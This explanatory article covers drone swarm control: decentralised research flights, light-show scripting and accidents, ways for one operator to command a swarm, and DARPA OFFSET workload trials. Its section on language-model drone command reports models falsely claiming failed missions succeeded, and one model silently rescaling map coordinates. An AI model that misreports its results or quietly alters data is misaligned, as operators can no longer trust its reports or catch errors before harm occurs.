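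Other recent research flights have used few drones. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reports six outdoor flights of eight drones each. The drones' limited onboard computers checked during flight whether they could collide. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) describes four drones that flew outdoors without external positioning and sent one another their predicted paths. Their onboard computers could compare fewer possible manoeuvres per decision than the workstation used for simulations.

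*SwarmNxt* (2026) shows more clearly how much computation vision requires. Six drones avoided one another in a room 8 metres square while motion-capture cameras tracked them. Four then flew among obstacles, using their own cameras in addition to motion capture. Estimating depth from the images used 95 per cent of each drone's graphics processor capacity, and the drone could update its estimates only about seven times a second. The drones strayed from their planned paths by 7.5 cm on average and 30 cm at most, within the planner's safety margin of 45 cm.

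These swarms are all much smaller than Balázs and colleagues' flight of 100 drones, which still appears to be the largest decentralised flight that researchers have documented in detail. They are smaller because they had to detect obstacles or did much more planning on board, while the 100 drones flew in open air with satellite positioning.

### Thirty thousand drones and a script

Light shows fly far more drones, but those drones make hardly any choices on board. The record is 33,615 drones airborne at once, set in the Chinese city of Chengdu on 20 May 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*. DroneXL (2026) reports a separate record, 22,580 in February, for drones run from a single computer. A later show in Texas won other kinds of records, including one for drawing a mythical creature with 10,183 drones, according to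 Li (2026), in *How a spectacular aerial show brought Chinese drone tech to the fore*.

Drones don't have to decide where to go just because there are many of them, since 33,615 can fly together in a show without doing so. Shows that large do need automation, because nobody could hire and coordinate that many pilots.

Designers first turn each picture into a set of points in the air. Software then assigns a drone to every point and calculates paths between pictures that keep the drones apart. With 33,615 drones, about 565 million pairs could in principle collide, but a computer on the ground can calculate the paths before the flight, without a tight time limit, and ignore pairs that are never close. The operator uploads one path to each drone, and all the drones follow a common clock.

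Skybrush, which makes drone-show software, says the ground station doesn't steer the drones during a show and the drones don't communicate with one another. Each drone balances itself and corrects for wind on board, but an operator can still take control of any or all drones through backup radio links. Verge Aero, a drone-show company, says a fixed station on the ground sends corrections that make satellite positioning precise enough for tight formations.

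Guinness World Records credits the Chengdu organisers with "distributed control" of the drones, but this isn't evidence that the drones coordinated among themselves, because the phrase could describe several computers sharing the work.

A script works as long as the scene is known, the obstacles are known and don't move, and the drones are reliable, according to *Holodeck* (2021), a proposal for displays made of tiny drones. Planning for broken drones is difficult. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (2026) trains a neural network to predict where a failing drone will fall, based on its last movements.

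Two accidents show how these assumptions can fail. On 21 December 2024, a show in Orlando, Florida, launched about 500 drones, each weighing nearly a kilogram. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says the operator had not sent the file with the final flight paths and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. At 100 metres from the centre of rotation, that would put a drone 12 metres out of place. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child. The pilot let the rest of the show continue because stopping it seemed more dangerous.

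Drones that exchanged positions might have avoided some of those collisions, but they would not have corrected the rotation, which also placed the virtual boundary too close to the audience. Either the drones would have needed to detect the crowd themselves, or a person would have needed to catch the mistake.

The second accident happened at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, when 89 of up to 1,000 drones came down in the harbour. Skymagic, the operator, told LBC that some drones had begun emergency landings because their positioning had become unreliable. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports that radio interference was blamed. Scripted drones can fly without commands from the ground, but they still rely on radio signals from satellites.

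A decentralised swarm doesn't need pilots or a central planner, but it still needs good sensors, so it could have suffered the same failure. Balázs and colleagues' drones also needed stable satellite reception, and a drone that broadcasts a wrong position can mislead its neighbours.

### Central, decentralised and mixed designs

A central computer that knows every drone's position and goal can make one drone wait so that the whole group gets through faster. *An Efficient Real-Time Planning Method for Swarm Robotics* (2025) shows this with drones that had to pass through narrow gaps indoors. The central planner staggered their arrival, and they stayed more than 0.8 metres apart at speeds of up to 1.6 metres a second. Central planning also lets people check the plan before take-off, and the drones need less equipment.

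*Innovation From Above* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says operators of several drones have generally controlled them centrally over mobile networks. Fraunhofer is developing a decentralised network that it expects to be more flexible and less prone to interference.

Balázs and colleagues argue that a central system has a single point of failure, needs very stable communication and adapts poorly to change. The computation needed to find the best set of paths can also grow very rapidly with the number of drones. In 2023, the largest swarm they knew of with central, real-time planning of collision-free paths had 20 miniature drones and flew indoors. That swarm is a fairer comparison with their own swarm of 100 than a light show is, because both had to respond during the flight.

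Under central control, the scripted Crazyflies flew 0.4 metres apart in a laboratory, while Vásárhelyi and colleagues' decentralised flock usually kept at least 12 metres between neighbours outdoors. Most of that difference comes from the laboratory's more precise positioning equipment. The outdoor drones also flew faster, so they needed more room to brake. With equally good positioning, decentralised drones could fly closer together, although each would still have to allow for late messages and for neighbours that change course.

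Many designs combine the two approaches. CLIPSwarm assigns destinations centrally and uses a reciprocal rule to avoid collisions on the way. Even Balázs and colleagues' drones received positioning corrections from a ground station, which ran Skybrush's show software. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights in which a light-show company's control system handled take-off, landing and the outer boundary, and a flocking controller took over once the drones were airborne.

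For a show over an empty lake, a script is cheaper and easier to check than onboard coordination. Drones searching a collapsed building have no reliable map on which to base a script, so they need to avoid obstacles and one another without waiting for instructions from the ground. A team searching open country could use a mixed design, where a ground computer assigns the areas and the drones avoid obstacles and one another on their own. If the link to the ground computer failed, the drones could finish the areas they already had, but they would need an auction or a similar method to reassign a crashed drone's areas.

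## How does one person command a swarm as a whole?

Drones that avoid one another and divide up tasks by themselves can take one short order as a group, so commanding them doesn't become more complex as the swarm grows. But such an order can't specify where each drone should go. The drones determine the rest using their own rules, and the operator has to anticipate the result.

In their survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to give such orders. The operator can choose a behaviour, change its settings, place markers in the environment or steer a few leaders. To compare them, suppose thirty drones are flying over a forest and the operator wants them to search a clearing to the east.

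### Four ways to give an order

The simplest way is to choose from a library of preprogrammed behaviours. The operator sends "search" and the outline of the clearing, and the drones work out which of them flies where and how to keep apart. The Perdix plays worked this way, as did the tactics in later trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The order is short enough for even a slow radio link, but the operator can't ask for anything missing from the library or decide which drone checks the northern edge. The operator also has to recognise what the swarm is doing before choosing the next command, which Kolling and colleagues consider harder than transmitting it.

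Changing a setting is less direct. If the drones keep 10 metres apart and the operator raises the distance to 20, they work out new positions and spread over about four times the area, which may or may not include the clearing. The effect can be hard to predict. In a well-known model of animal groups, the same flocking rules can produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or a flock moving in one direction, depending on the distances at which each rule applies and how the group starts out. The survey found hardly any tests of this method with human operators, and designers usually fix the settings before the flight.

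A marker applies to a place instead of a group. The operator puts a virtual beacon in the clearing, and any drone that comes within range starts searching. The beacon stays active, so drones that arrive ten minutes later also search without a new command, and the operator doesn't need to know where they were. But the operator doesn't choose which drones respond, or how many. Some researchers use markers that fade with time, like the scent trails of ants, and people have used them to direct up to 50,000 simulated robots.

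Finally, the operator can steer one drone towards the clearing and let the others follow. This gives the closest control over the group's path, but continuous steering needs a fast radio link and much of the operator's attention. The operator also has to allow for the time the leader's influence takes to spread. If the followers can identify the leader, they can copy its heading. Otherwise, the leader only shifts the group's average heading. When one drone in a group of ten turns by 90 degrees and all ten then average their headings, the group turns by only 9 degrees in the first round. The survey reports that identifiable leaders generally gave operators better control, while anonymous ones did better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

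These methods don't help much when the thirty drones have several different jobs, so operators tend to split the swarm into groups. If five groups don't affect one another, the operator has five things to manage, and the fan-out formula applies to the groups as it did to single drones. If the groups cross paths or compete for the same space, the operator's work grows faster than the number of groups. A hundred drones that are easy to command on one shared task can therefore become hard to command when they have ten.

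### Selecting robots or placing beacons

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared two of these methods in a simulation with 32 participants, mostly students. During five-minute missions, people appeared at random places on a map, and robots had to get close enough to collect information about them. The information lost value while no robot was near. Robots could communicate only over short distances, so some had to stay behind as a relay chain to the base.

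Each participant used either selection or beacons. With selection, they dragged a rectangle around robots and chose a behaviour for them, such as stopping, spreading out or moving to a point. With beacons, they placed a circle on the map, and every robot inside it adopted the circle's behaviour until the participant removed it. Both groups had the same seven behaviours. The researchers also ran a simple program without an operator, in which robots wandered at random and approached anyone they detected.

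| Average score with 100 robots | Selection | Beacons | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five maps | 779 | 627 | 847 |
| Four maps with obstacles | 719 | 590 | 695 |

Human operators performed better with selection than with beacons, but the simple program outperformed both overall because it did so well on the open map. Obstacles reduced the program's performance more than the operators'.

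On two of the maps, the researchers also varied the swarm from 50 to 200 robots. They gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors and radios, so that every swarm had about the same total ability. The program's score did not change significantly, but people did worse as the number of robots grew. In the lines that Kolling and colleagues fitted to the results, selection fell from about 690 points with 50 robots to about 570 with 200, and beacons fell from about 690 to about 465.

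With larger swarms, participants applied each command to more robots rather than sending more commands. Their effort stayed roughly constant, as the theory of command complexity predicts, but they had less control over each robot, and their scores fell. A method can therefore have constant complexity and still work less well with more robots.

Beacons made this worse because each instruction affected about 30 robots on average, compared with 10 for selection. A beacon could pull in robots already doing something useful, and participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. Practice might narrow the gap. Beacons also suit some jobs better, such as guiding a stream of robots around the same obstacle, because the operator only has to set them up once.

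The program had an advantage over the human operators it beat, because its robots automatically approached anyone they detected and the participants' robots did not. To imitate this with beacons, an operator would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes. The researchers withheld the function on purpose, because designers can't foresee every mission. But two more advanced programs outscored the participants on every map, so people added little to a task that programmers could define completely in advance. The experiment did not test the situations in which an operator should matter most, such as a change in the purpose of the mission.

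### When it pays to wait

An operator can also do harm by giving orders too often, because the drones need time to align after each one. Suppose three drones are flying side by side at 5 metres a second when the operator orders them to turn east. Because of compass errors, the outer two set off on headings 90 degrees apart and separate at about 7 metres a second. The drones correct this by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every 2 seconds, and each round halves the angle between the outer two. After 8 seconds the angle is under 6 degrees, and the outer drones are separating at only half a metre a second.

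Suppose the operator sends a new heading every 2 seconds, and each one brings fresh errors of the same size. The drones have time for only one round of averaging before the next heading arrives. The difference never falls below 45 degrees, and the formation scatters. The operator may see this and send another correction, which makes the scattering worse.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* introduces the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of waiting before giving a swarm its next command. A swarm may need to be left alone for a while before it does what the operator asked. This is almost the reverse of "neglect time", which reflects how a robot working alone tends to do worse the longer its operator ignores it.

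Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for this effect in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, using 21 participants and 40 simulated ground robots. Participants sent headings to the whole swarm to find targets in an open area 100 metres square. Each robot received each heading with a random error, then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over a target without finding it. Participants could also order the robots to move closer together and space themselves evenly.

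Each participant did the task three times: without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions. The researchers also measured how closely the robots were linked to their neighbours, and higher numbers meant a more cohesive swarm.

| Condition | Commands | Cohesion | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
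| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay forced people to wait for the result of each command. They gave 36 per cent fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. But they also found fewer targets, so the extra cohesion did not make up for working with old information. The predictive display removed most of the loss in targets found.

Participants developed two strategies, and both worked. Some often ordered the robots to close up, which covered more ground but made the swarm's heading less accurate. Others gave the robots time to agree on a heading and accepted a looser group. According to the later survey, the experiment showed that people who gave frequent commands performed worse. That claim is stronger than what Walker and colleagues report in this paper, which is that frequent commands gave operators more control over where the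 swarm went but reduced cohesion and coverage.

Frequent commands can even help. In the comparison of selection and beacons, people who used selection with 200 robots scored higher the more commands they gave, with a correlation of 0.79. Those robots could begin most of their behaviours without first agreeing on anything, so interruptions probably disrupted them little. Better players may also simply have given more commands. The right interval depends on how long the drones need to settle, which an operator can't easily judge by eye. According to the survey, participants in a later experiment learned to approximate the best moment with practice. A display could help by showing how close the drones are to completing the last command.

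### Five hundred robots and one signal

Some laboratory robots are too small to carry a computer, so researchers move them all with a single magnetic field or another shared signal. Such a swarm needs no coordination of its own because every robot receives the same push at the same time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game based on this method, in which players used the arrow keys to steer up to 500 simulated robots. The researchers recorded more than 11,000 sessions.

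In one task, the robots had to push a large hexagonal block through an S-shaped maze, and players were fastest with about 130 robots. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports three years of results from the same website, with more than 5,000 players and 20,000 experiments. Completion times rose only gradually between 50 and 500 robots. Players with 500 robots still pressed the same four keys, so they did not reach a fan-out plateau like the one that appeared with six robots in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

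The game shows that people without special training can direct hundreds of robots that make no decisions at all. It does not show that more robots get more work done. The designers kept the swarm's total pushing force constant, so 500 robots pushed no harder than 50. The website also saved only successful attempts, so the data can't reveal whether players gave up more often with large swarms.

This works because the block responds to the robots' combined push, regardless of which robots are pushing. Players don't need to see the individual robots. In a test with 100 of them, people finished faster when the screen showed only the swarm's average position than when it showed every robot. Testers said keeping track of 100 robots was overwhelming.

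Giving the robots different jobs is another matter. Suppose two robots are at positions x₁ and x₂ along a corridor, and the signal moves both by a distance u. The gap between them is then:

(x₁ + u) − (x₂ + u) = x₁ − x₂

A shared signal moves identical robots by the same amount, so two robots that start 3 metres apart in open space stay 3 metres apart however long the operator steers. Shahrokhi and colleagues prove more generally that a shared signal can control the average position of any number of identical robots but can't position them independently in open space. Shared commands alone can't send one robot into a room on the left and another into a room on the right, but a wall can help by stopping one robot while the other keeps moving.

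Players managed to arrange up to ten robots in a pattern by using a square obstacle in this way. But Becker and colleagues found that when each robot's position mattered, the time needed again increased roughly in proportion to the number of robots, and fewer players succeeded with the larger patterns.

A drone swarm can use a shared signal for the simplest orders, such as "everyone climb 10 metres" or "everyone fly east". The drones would still have to balance themselves, correct for wind and keep apart, because unlike the robots in the game, they can't bump into one another harmlessly. To search different rooms, they would need either a separate message for each drone or the ability to divide the rooms among themselves.

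### Orders in plain language

In all these methods, the operator has to learn what the buttons, settings or markers do. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could let the operator write a sentence instead. The model chooses behaviours, works out settings and sends the commands. It can also combine functions in ways nobody set up in advance. For example, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, asked models to find the nearest hospital with an online map service and fly a simulated drone there and back. The models completed 37 of 51 scored flights.

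Results with groups of drones vary widely. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with ten simulated drones on four missions, and ran each combination ten times. Drones had to photograph a rectangular area, fly in a star formation, or collect readings from ground sensors and decide whether a field needed irrigation. For the first task, the models sometimes had a planning tool that calculated where each drone should go. The table shows the success rates of the four larger or more successful models.

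| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fly in a star formation | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Irrigation | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, completed no irrigation missions. GPT-5.2 had a perfect score without the planning tool, but that version was easier to pass. Only one drone had to take off and land inside the rectangle, and none could collide. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place and land safely. GPT-5.2 often got the drones into position but then failed to land them or switch off their motors.

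The irrigation mission exposed a different weakness. The rule was to water the field if average humidity was at most 57 per cent or average temperature was at least 30 degrees. A few lines of ordinary code would have applied this rule correctly every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent, with one watering too often and the other too rarely.

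Iannoli and colleagues made the star formation deliberately difficult by sending drones to distant places in the star, so that their paths were likely to cross. The model had to manage these crossings, but drones following their own rules for reciprocal collision avoidance would handle them better and faster without the model.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and gave them less to do. The operator writes a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A model marks places to inspect on an old aerial map, and ordinary software divides them among the drones and calculates the routes. A smaller model then checks each drone's images for signs of fire, or of whatever else the mission concerns. In simulations with one to five drones and three different models, the system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions.

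The team stopped using the model to calculate routes after one model, in an early version, changed the scale of the map coordinates without notice and shifted every route. An operator who checked only the original sentence would not have seen the error. The finished system shows the chosen places on a map before the drones leave, so the operator may notice that a house is missing. In five of the eleven failed missions, the model had not marked any place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image checker missed it.

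Even the successful missions left the operator with work. A typical mission returned 37 images as possible sightings, and in the wildfire missions typically 43 per cent of them did not show the fire. Extra drones also saved less time than one might expect. The average flight time for N drones was roughly:

332 + 174/N seconds

One drone took about 506 seconds by this formula, and five took about 367. Adding more drones could not bring the time below 332 seconds, because each drone still had to fly from the base to the search area and back.

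Operators also need to know whether their orders succeeded, and language models don't report this reliably. Ramos Silva and Burke used recorded flight data to score 1,037 flights, nearly all in simulation and all with one aircraft at a time. In 62 of the 124 failed flights, or half, the model reported that the mission had succeeded. Some of these errors began with the control software, which returned "success" when it accepted a command to move, before the drone had moved. In 34 cases, the false claim originated with the model.

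The models also kept time badly. When told to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 flights. A typical model took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds per reasoning step, with no guaranteed maximum, so it could not be relied on to avoid collisions. Ordinary software was a more dependable check. In 110 flights where the models were ordered to a point outside the permitted area, they declined 48 times and the control software blocked the other 62.

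None of the three papers tested how well human operators worked with these systems, and Sautenkov and colleagues describe their statements about operators as hypotheses. It is therefore unknown whether operators work faster with plain language than by drawing on a map, or whether they notice a misplaced route in time. The experiments suggest a sensible division of labour in which the model interprets the request, conventional software plans and checks the flight, and the operator sees the plan and the recorded results.

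### Supply flights in Ukraine

Group control is already used in practice, though the best-documented use is modest. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for delivering cargo at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator sees all of them on one screen, can switch between them with a click, and flies each one by hand only in the last minutes of its mission.

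This is closer to a fleet under one supervisor than to a self-coordinating swarm, because one system plans the routes and the drones don't need to coordinate with each other. The operator gives a group order for the part of the flight that software handles well and takes over when human judgement matters more, such as when the drop point is under trees or someone is standing on it.

The manual stage brings back the limits of individual control. Suppose it takes 3 minutes per drone. If the drones arrive 3 minutes apart, one operator can complete 20 deliveries an hour. If six arrive together, the last one waits 15 minutes, which could exhaust its battery. Launching the drones one after another avoids this queue, but adding drones doesn't speed up deliveries once the operator is fully occupied.

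The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first to use the system regularly and doubled its deliveries within a month, according to *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Texty based on the ministry's announcement. The report doesn't include how many drones each operator handled, how many were lost, or whether the battalion also received more aircraft that month, so the doubling is encouraging but can't be credited to group control alone. The ministry overstates its case when it calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, since it also says they rely on secure communications to orient themselves. The ministry now plans to extend the system to more units.

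## What happened when one person supervised a hundred robots?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has published little about how hard its operators work, but researchers measured this in a much larger American trial. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) had two teams develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. The final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

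A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN fitted its commanders with body sensors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer "Yes!" One person directed about a hundred vehicles with group commands, though some were simulated. The commanders had the most trouble when they had to choose vehicles one at a time or when their information was out of date.

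### The robots and their mission

The team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183, all fairly cheap commercial models. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, list them:

| Vehicle | Number | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aion R1 ground robot | 44 | 43 × 49 cm | about $3,600 |
| 3DR Solo drone | 40 | 26 × 19 cm | about $750 |
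| Uvify IFO-S drone | 21 | 28 × 28 cm | about $3,900 |
| VOXL M500 drone | 69 | 39 × 39 cm | about $2,300 |
| Micro-Seeker drone | 9 | 19 × 19 cm | about $2,700 |

Even the smallest drone was about twice as wide as a nano drone. The vehicles carried cameras, mobile-network modems and extra computers.

Their mission was to search the town for an important target and secure it. Printed square codes called AprilTags stood in for civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and useful information. When a camera read a tag, software looked up what it represented. Some tags came with Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop work until a "medic" revived it.

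### From one order to many routes

The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a miniature model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle displayed its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route. Panels on either side listed the tasks in progress and the known hazards, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

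To inspect a building, the commander could point at it and choose the "surveil" tactic. A central program called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free drones with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and planned its own route by generating random paths until one reached the building. It descended to read the tags, sometimes to about 5 metres above the ground, and returned to its starting place. If its battery ran low, another drone could take over the task.

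Commanders could also start a whole stage of a prepared plan with one signal. On 16 November, the opening plan contained only eight surveil tactics, each covering several buildings. Commanders could choose the vehicles for a task themselves instead of leaving it to the dispatcher, but this took more time.

### How many vehicles took part

The best-documented shift was on 16 November, when official visitors came to watch. The team placed 91 real vehicles (81 drones and 10 ground robots) in the launch area and tried to keep as many as possible moving for half an hour. The commander deployed 74 of them, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, which brought the number of different vehicles deployed to 103.

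That figure counts every vehicle that took part at some point, not how many were moving at once. The drones had only 10 to 20 minutes of battery life, and many came back early after tags neutralised them. In the other single-commander shifts with workload data, the team never deployed a hundred real vehicles either. It had 118 ready on 17 November, but network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground, and it later restarted with 81.

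Simulated vehicles looked almost the same as real ones on the commander's display and took the same orders, so they were a reasonable test of the interface. But they always carried out their orders and never blocked one another, which left the commander with fewer problems to solve.

### Measuring the commanders' workload

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter measured noise. Neural networks estimated mental, physical, speaking and listening workload from these measurements. Measuring visual workload required an eye tracker, which the commander couldn't wear with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a computer model of a person supervising one large drone. They combined the five estimates into a score every five seconds and counted 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

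Across twelve shifts they collected 12,181 usable scores, or about 17 hours' worth. Of these, 377 were in the overload range, about 31 minutes in total. The paper reports this as 3.2 per cent, although 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1 per cent. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

The table shows six of the shifts, with the two commanders labelled A and B.

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Share of scores in overload |
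|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | A | up to 93 real, up to 118 simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | B | 118 real, later 81; up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | A | 31 real | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 2.3% |

Overload did not simply increase with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came in a session with 26 simulated vehicles, held in a hotel conference room. The longest period of overload came on 17 November, when commander B was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept failing.

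What the commander was doing seems to have mattered more. On 16 November, 16 per cent of scores were in the overload range during the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, compared with under 5 per cent afterwards. Commanders usually gave stuck vehicles time to find their own way out. With visitors present, commander B made more work by stepping in sooner and giving extra orders. The highest score came while B was trying to work out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised.

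The scores are rough. Stress also raises heart rate, and B reported maximum stress shortly before the visitors' demonstration, so some of the apparent physical workload was probably stress. The visual estimate could be too low, because following a hundred vehicles through a headset is probably more visually demanding than watching one, and a fixed average can't rise at busy moments. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

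On average, the commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100, lower than the estimated 47. But they gave ratings only about every ten minutes, so the ratings could miss short peaks. During one peak on 17 November, the planned rating was missed because of the distraction.

### Choosing vehicles one by one

The commanders' accounts are the trial's most direct evidence on individual control. Commander A reported feeling "red lined" when continually having to name vehicles because the dispatcher's choices were unreliable. In an early shift, the dispatcher had assigned tasks without distinguishing between real and simulated vehicles. A then had to pick only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing a mistake could endanger the safety staff there.

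One commander called selecting single vehicles "not only tedious, but error prone". Whenever the commanders had to do it, they had no attention left for higher-level tasks. Commander B, who had most of the overload scores, did not recall being too overloaded to perform well.

Suppose it takes 5 seconds to check and select one vehicle. Choosing five drones for a building would take 25 seconds. On 16 November, B prepared a single tactic for nearly sixty vehicles. Choosing those individually would have taken about 5 minutes, a quarter to a half of a drone's battery life. With a dependable dispatcher to select the vehicles automatically, either job takes one command. If the dispatcher becomes unreliable, the operator's effort can go from nearly constant to growing with every vehicle.

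Precise positioning was also difficult. Some tags required a robot to come close enough to disable them without being neutralised, and a few required several robots at once. One account described placing waypoints within about 60 cm of a tag's expected position, but satellite positioning could be off by several metres.

Both commanders said that talking to colleagues raised their workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. Adams made a similar point about communication in her later work on delivery drones.

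### Orders based on old information

The vehicles communicated through a mobile network that needed a clear line to its base station, so buildings often cut them off. At one point, position reports backed up until they were at least half a minute old. The team kept giving orders without knowing the vehicles' current positions.

A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 150 metres in half a minute, about half the width of the mock town. The commander could therefore see a drone above one building when it had already reached another. The drones could still plan routes on board, but they received one another's positions through the dispatcher, so the same delay could also have made collisions harder to avoid.

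The mission on 17 November went worse, in gusts that reached 28 miles an hour (45 km/h). Commander B launched it at 13:31, but the display was not receiving the vehicles' positions. Almost immediately, 3DR Solo drones began falling from the sky. Colleagues were asking B to bring the drones back, but B had to restore the connection first and did not begin ordering the remaining Solos to return until 13:37. The team's main explanation is that the wind tilted the drones beyond a set limit and they stopped correcting their balance. Automatic balancing had removed the need for a pilot. When it failed, one person had to deal with several falling aircraft without knowing where they were.

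### Too many drones in one place

Launch space can also limit a swarm's size before the commander's attention does. Satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres, so the team's procedure was to keep vehicles 5 metres apart in the launch area. At that spacing, 240 vehicles in a 15-by-16 block cover 5,250 square metres, more than three times the space available at Fort Campbell. Even with smaller safety distances that didn't fully allow for the positioning error, Brown and Adams could fit only 206 of a planned 240 vehicles into the area they expected to have.

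Drones also blocked one another in the air. A drone that couldn't find a clear route hovered and kept replanning, which used up its battery. The commander could "nudge" it to a different height or send it home, but either action required another order.

Brown and Adams studied these blockages in 1,600 simulated missions, each with 60 drones surveying 12 buildings. Wider spacing in the launch area reduced the total time that drones were blocked, but often increased the number of separate blockages. This was because tightly packed drones could stay stuck too long to reach another obstacle. Launching in two or three waves, 90 seconds apart, generally reduced the delays. Six waves sometimes made them worse, and the best number of waves depended on which buildings the drones had to visit.

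Most blockages during the real flights of 16 November were short. Of the 241 that lasted a minute or less, 195 lasted under 30 seconds. This suggests that waiting was often better than intervening. Blockages tended to be more frequent in minutes when the commander issued more tactics, with a correlation of 0.45, although this doesn't prove that the orders caused them.

Brown and Adams did not vary the number of drones in their simulations. For the effect of numbers, they cite a 2002 study by Lerman and Galstyan, which found that adding robots first increases a swarm's total output, even as each robot achieves less, but eventually reduces it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of n robots produces 10 − 0.05n units of work. The total is then:

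n × (10 − 0.05n)

Fifty robots produce 375 units and a hundred produce 500, but 150 produce only 375. An operator able to supervise 150 drones would therefore get more done by flying only 100.

### A second team and 174 vehicles

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) provides stronger evidence of how many robots one person can control. It describes RISE, the system used by the other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman. The team brought 274 vehicles to Fort Campbell, and one operator controlled 174 real ones at the same time, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

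The operator used a laptop and drew orders on a map with a mouse. One opening plan used nine tactics and 14 drawn areas, routes and other marks to send out all the available vehicles. Software divided each tactic into jobs and broadcast them, and the vehicles replied with bids based on their distance, battery and condition. A central program then chose the winning bids. Taranta and colleagues preferred this to an auction without an auctioneer because it made the swarm easier to control and used less radio capacity. But if the central program failed, nobody could command the swarm.

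RISE vehicles relayed one another's messages, so they depended less on a fixed base station. Standard robot-messaging software had overloaded their radios when there were more than a few tens of vehicles. The team wrote its own version, which let a vehicle send one message to a whole group instead of a separate copy to each member.

RISE also divided the work among more people. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator turned those decisions into tactics. An engineer monitored the network and the vehicles' condition, while a field officer ran the launch area with eight or nine helpers. That makes 12 or 13 people for 174 vehicles, about 14 per person. Taranta and colleagues report that each role held about as much responsibility as one person could handle, but they give no workload measurements and leave a user study for later.

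In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes. But the ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. At times, hardware errors and missing functions left the operator with no useful orders to give, and vehicles stood idle. The robots' abilities seem to have limited the swarm more than the operator's attention did.

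### How far the claim holds

RISE shows that one operator can direct well over a hundred real vehicles, while the Raytheon-led team measured workload with fewer real ones. Neither team measured the workload of one person supervising a hundred real vehicles, but together their results make it plausible that a trained person could supervise that many with capable robots and a support crew.

It is unclear how much training a commander needs. Both commanders in the workload study had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week. Adams and colleagues say a team member had to take the role because of the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. That is reasonable, but the results don't show how well a newly trained soldier or firefighter would cope.

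Colleagues also helped the commanders by changing batteries, watching for danger, running the dispatcher and reviving neutralised drones. One team member could tell the commander which plan or tactic to use, so the commander didn't make every decision about the mission.

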